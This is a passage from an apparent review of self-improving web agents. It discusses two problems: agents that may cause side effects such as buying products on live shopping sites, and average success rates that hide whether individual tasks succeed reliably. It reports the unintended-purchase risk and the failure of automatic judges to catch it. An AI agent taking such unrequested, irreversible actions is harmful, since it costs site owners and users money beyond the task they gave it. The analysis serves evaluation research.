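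WebChallenger's crawler skips buttons that submit, save or delete, but only if it recognizes them. A button labeled "Continue" may open another form on one site and charge a credit card on the next. The personas in Chen's method do submit forms, so one of them could place an order on a live shopping site.

Automatic judges can't reliably detect the damage afterwards. Lù and colleagues also asked judges whether an agent had done anything unnecessary that could have unintended effects, such as buying extra products. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, more than nine in ten warnings were false alarms. Side effects were still difficult for the newer judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* to detect. Rosset and colleagues gave their judge a separate check for side effects, but it runs after the agent has acted, so it can't undo a purchase.

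A read-only account would prevent most accidents, but the agent would learn nothing about the buttons it can't use. It could try those buttons on a test copy of the site, which the shop's owner can set up but someone exploring another company's website usually can't.

### What a 60% average hides

The shop's owner needs the order report every month, so it matters whether the agent can produce it every time. Most studies report only an average success rate, and very different agents can have the same average.

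| Agent with a 60% average | Tasks completed in all three attempts (%) | Tasks completed at least once in three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always completes the same 60% of tasks | 60 | 60 |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 22 | 94 |

If the agent always completes the same tasks, the owner can give it those and leave the rest to employees, but if it has a 60% chance of completing each task, someone has to check every answer.

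Zhang and colleagues report the spread across three runs. On 134 ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms, ADAMEM completed 58.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If every task had a 58.2% chance of success, independent of the others, the standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.582 \times 0.418}{134}} \approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 points. The reported spread is therefore about what an agent with no reliable tasks at all would produce. Three runs are too few to show that this was the case, but a fairly steady average clearly doesn't mean that the individual tasks are reliable. Liu and colleagues give a single figure for each WebCoach set-up, so their results don't show even this much.

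SKILL.nb provides more direct evidence. El Hattami and colleagues reran tasks three times after each system had completed them once, using its saved memory under slightly different conditions. Multiplying the original success rate by the share of these tasks that succeeded in all three reruns gives a rough estimate of how many tasks succeed four times in a row.

| System | Completed once (%) | Of those, survived three more runs (%) | Completed four times, estimated (%) |
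|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 46.4 | 71.6 | 33 |
| ReasoningBank | 49.8 | 76.2 | 38 |
| SKILL.nb | 53.7 | 91.7 | 49 |

SKILL.nb's lead over Agent Workflow Memory grows from 7 points to 16 when the score accounts for reliability. The conditions were favorable, since each agent had already solved the task and kept what it learned, but Agent Workflow Memory still failed to repeat its success in more than a quarter of cases.
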